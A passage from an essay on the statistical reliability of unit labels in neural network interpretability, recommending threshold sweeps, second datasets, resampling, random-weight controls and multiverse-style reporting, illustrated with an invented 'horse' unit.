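No one seems to have counted how many papers on unit labels state their threshold or try a second dataset. The closest audit is about causal claims. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten interpretability papers for identification assumptions, the conditions under which an experiment would show that some part of a network causes a behaviour. None had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five of the ten treated a good score on some measure as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true.

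Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and only one person coded them, so the audit cannot show how common the omission is. A larger audit of 30 papers, with two coders, also found no such sections, but it adds almost nothing because the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, where a section in the body of a paper would not appear. When the coders rated how far each paper disclosed the assumptions, they agreed on only 57% of the papers.

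*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) makes a criticism more relevant to unit labels: many works do not check whether their findings hold across architectures, datasets and tasks.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the broadest statistical criticism. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The 2025 paper reports a similar result for a BERT model with random weights, whose activations appeared to contain information about whether film reviews were positive.

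Network Dissection also makes many comparisons. Testing 256 units against 1,197 concepts produces 306,432 scores. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) proposes that statisticians develop ways to correct for this when researchers screen thousands of neurons. A correction would help with the number of concepts and units, which is known, but less with the number of settings that someone tried or might have tried. Simmons and colleagues rejected such corrections for psychology for this reason, and because researchers would also have to choose how to make the correction.

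*Dead Salmons* separates four kinds of failure, which apply to unit labels roughly as follows:

| Failure | In a unit label | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | another sample of images gives another label | resampling |
| Misspecification | even the best concept on the list fits badly | the score itself |
| Non-identifiability | several concepts fit equally well, such as "airplane" and "airplane in the sky" | the runner-up labels, and images that separate the concepts |
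| Mismatch between measurement and claim | a label based on the top half percent of activations becomes a claim about everything the unit does | a statement of scope |

More data from the same source helps with estimation error but not with the other three.

*Dead Salmons* also recommends repeating every analysis on networks with random weights. With 20 such networks, a trained unit that outscores all of them has a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048. La Rosa and colleagues ran this kind of control on untrained networks, and it showed that their colour labels were defaults. *Dead Salmons* calls this test a low bar. A unit that passes has learned something, but its label may still be wrong.

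### Reporting all the reasonable analyses

Researchers can run all the reasonable analyses and publish every result rather than defend a single analysis. Steegen et al. (2016) call this a multiverse analysis. They applied it to a study reporting that the link between women's fertility and their religiosity depended on whether they were single (p = 0.012). There were five ways to define the fertile days, two ways to estimate the cycle, three ways to sort women by relationship, and two criteria for excluding participants, one with three options and the other with two. Of the 180 possible combinations, 60 contained incompatible choices. Only seven of the remaining 120 gave a significant result, and about six would be expected if there were no effect.

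*Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) brought the method to machine learning and showed that claims about which training algorithm is better depend heavily on the learning rate. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) varied nine decisions to produce 3,072 analyses of a published dataset, only six of which reproduced the original findings.

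A multiverse analysis is unusually easy to set up for unit labels because the choices are few and can all be automated. It would also show which choice matters most. One could hold the dataset fixed and count how many labels change with the threshold, then hold the threshold fixed and count how many change with the dataset. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) gives a general method for calculating how much each decision affects the results, including decisions that have little effect on average but matter in rare combinations.

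The share of analyses that give a label depends on which analyses the researcher includes, so it is not the probability that the label is right. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* warns that researchers can add or omit analysis paths selectively. For example, the invented unit was labelled "horse" at a tau of 0.005 and "brown" at 0.04. If the researcher adds settings of 0.08, 0.16 and 0.32, "brown" will beat "horse" at all three, because horses cover too few pixels to score well against such large masks. "Horse" then wins at one setting out of five, whereas it could win at four of the five settings from 0.0025 to 0.04.

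*Agentic Path Maps* (2026) adds that many poorly justified alternatives can hide a real effect, and that no multiverse is the correct one. For example, a tau of 0.32 is poorly justified if the goal is to find what excites a unit most. Researchers should therefore give a reason for each setting, and readers should look at where the label changes rather than count how many settings produce each label.

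### A reporting procedure

A full multiverse is more than most labels need. The following steps cover the choices that have changed labels in experiments:

1. Name the probe dataset, the concept vocabulary, the activation threshold, the score and the IoU cutoff. Give the threshold both as tau and as the activation value T, because tau only fixes a share of the dataset. Simmons and colleagues suggest using the word "only" in such lists, as in "IoU was the only score we tried", so that an incomplete list becomes a false statement.
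2. Sweep the activation threshold and give the leading label at each setting. If a small concept gives way to a large one, check whether a score that allows for size gives the same result.
3. Repeat the labelling on a second dataset, once with the same tau and once with the same T. Report what share of each leading concept activates the unit on both datasets, since this share does not depend directly on how common the concept is.
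4. Resample the images about 100 times, as Yan and colleagues did, and report how often each label comes up. For circuits, Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a warning when the average overlap between resamples is below 0.8. That figure does not carry over to labels, which either match or do not.
5. Print the runner-up labels with their scores. Two or three are usually enough. When Ramaswamy and colleagues asked people to find listed concepts in pictures, the participants recognised 72% of those present with a list of eight, but only 57% with a list of 32.
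6. State the label's scope, meaning the kinds of input and the range of activations to which it applies.

The code should also be public, because a list of settings leaves out details such as whether the researchers applied the threshold before or after enlarging the activation map. Together, such details may have a large effect. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which many teams analysed the same question, and the differences that the researchers could identify explained only 2.6% of the variation in the results. Public code does not replace the written report, though, and Simmons and colleagues argue that readers should not have to rerun an analysis to learn that a result depends on one choice.

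Some researchers will fill in such a list without thinking. Lin and Liu expect this objection to their own disclosure rules, and reply that reviewers should distinguish real tests from boilerplate. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) describes a tool in which a language model checks whether a written explanation contains evidence for each item on a checklist. Such a tool could detect a missing threshold sweep, but it would be less useful for judging whether the second dataset differed enough from the first to be a serious test.

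### A sample report

The unit in this example is the invented one whose label changed from "horse" to "brown". Its threshold sweep, with three more settings, looks like this:

| tau | IoU for "horse" | IoU for "brown" | Leading label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.15 | 0.03 | horse |
| 0.005 | 0.22 | 0.05 | horse |
| 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.09 | horse |
| 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.16 | horse |
| 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.25 | brown |

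The rest of the report fits in one table:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit | unit 40, last convolutional layer of a scene classifier |
| Probe dataset | 20,000 countryside photographs; horses cover 0.6% of pixels, cows 0.4%, brown 8% |
| Concept vocabulary | 600 names of objects and colours |
| Activation threshold | tau = 0.005, T = 6.0 |
| Score and cutoff | IoU (the only score tried), 0.04 |
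| Label | horse, 0.22 |
| Runner-up labels | cow, 0.11; brown, 0.05; all others below 0.04 |
| Second dataset | 10,000 photographs of cattle farms; horses cover 0.05% of pixels, cows 1.5%, brown 9% |
| Labels there, with T = 6.0 | cow, 0.20; brown, 0.05; horse, 0.03 |
| Labels there, with tau = 0.005 | same order; T = 6.1 |
| Share of horse pixels above T = 6.0 | 33% on the first dataset, 32% on the second |
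| Share of cow pixels above T = 6.0 | 23% on both |
| Resampling, first dataset | "horse" in all 100 runs |
| 20 networks with random weights | highest IoU for any concept: 0.06 |
| Scope | strong activations on outdoor photographs of farms and countryside; not tested on indoor scenes, drawings or close-ups |

Without the checks, the report would have been "horse, IoU 0.22", and the identical results of the 100 resampling runs would have made it look very secure. On the second dataset, the label becomes "cow". T hardly changes, and the unit still responds to the same shares of horse and cow pixels, so the label changes because cows are 30 times as common as horses on the cattle farms. A fairer label would be "horses and, somewhat less, cows".

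The switch to "brown" at a tau of 0.04 matters less, because it mostly reflects how much of the dataset is brown. None of the random networks scored above 0.06, so "horse" is unlikely to be a default label.

The report still doesn't settle whether the unit responds to manes, large four-legged animals, or short hair on a curved surface. The runner-up label, "cow", suggests one of the last two, and testing the unit on pictures of deer, dogs and fur coats would help decide between them.

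### Which datasets to use

Published advice on choosing a probe dataset seems to conflict. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend one that resembles the network's training data, whereas *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* recommends testing on several datasets. A dataset that resembles the training data may not contain the inputs on which a label fails, but testing on several datasets may lead a researcher to reject a good label because it fails on inputs that the network never receives.

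The conflict is smaller if the datasets are used for different purposes. One that resembles the training data is a good source for the label itself. The others show how widely the label applies, and a failure on one of them narrows the stated scope without making the label wrong for the original kind of input. For the unit in the sample report, the cattle farms also showed that the first label was too specific even for countryside photographs.

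However, more than one dataset can resemble the training data. BERT was trained on both Wikipedia and novels, and neuron 221 had a different pattern on each. For a network with mixed training data, it makes more sense to label each unit separately on each major source than on a mixture. The two pieces of advice are then nearly the same.

The intended use of a label can also determine which probe dataset to choose. Someone who wants to monitor a chatbot with a neuron should test the neuron's label on the chatbot's own conversations, including hostile ones.

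### What the checks cost

Most of the checks take little compute for image networks. The slow step is running the network on the images, which is needed only once per dataset, so the 60 analyses need four runs. The thresholds, scores and resamples all reuse the stored activations, which for the last convolutional layer of AlexNet on Broden come to about 2.7 billion numbers, or 11 gigabytes at four bytes each. *Dead Salmons* points out that random controls need no retraining either.

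Using a second annotated dataset takes more work, because people have to mark every pixel or at least check a segmentation model's output. More work is also needed when a language model writes the descriptions, because each new corpus or selection of excerpts requires a new description for every neuron, and someone must then decide whether "court rulings" and "official decisions" count as the same label.

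Researchers can reduce the work by running the full procedure on a random sample of units. If 30 of 100 sampled units change their label on a second dataset, the share for the whole layer is probably between about 21% and 39%. Readers can use that range to judge how far to trust the other labels. Researchers should still run every step on each unit that an argument depends on, such as the snow, mountain, house and tree units in the account of how a network recognises ski resorts.

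Not every label needs this treatment. *Dead Salmons* exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses, and Simmons and colleagues ask only that researchers report such work as exploratory. Someone who skims thousands of labels to find a few neurons worth studying loses little if some labels are wrong, as long as a later experiment tests the chosen neurons directly.
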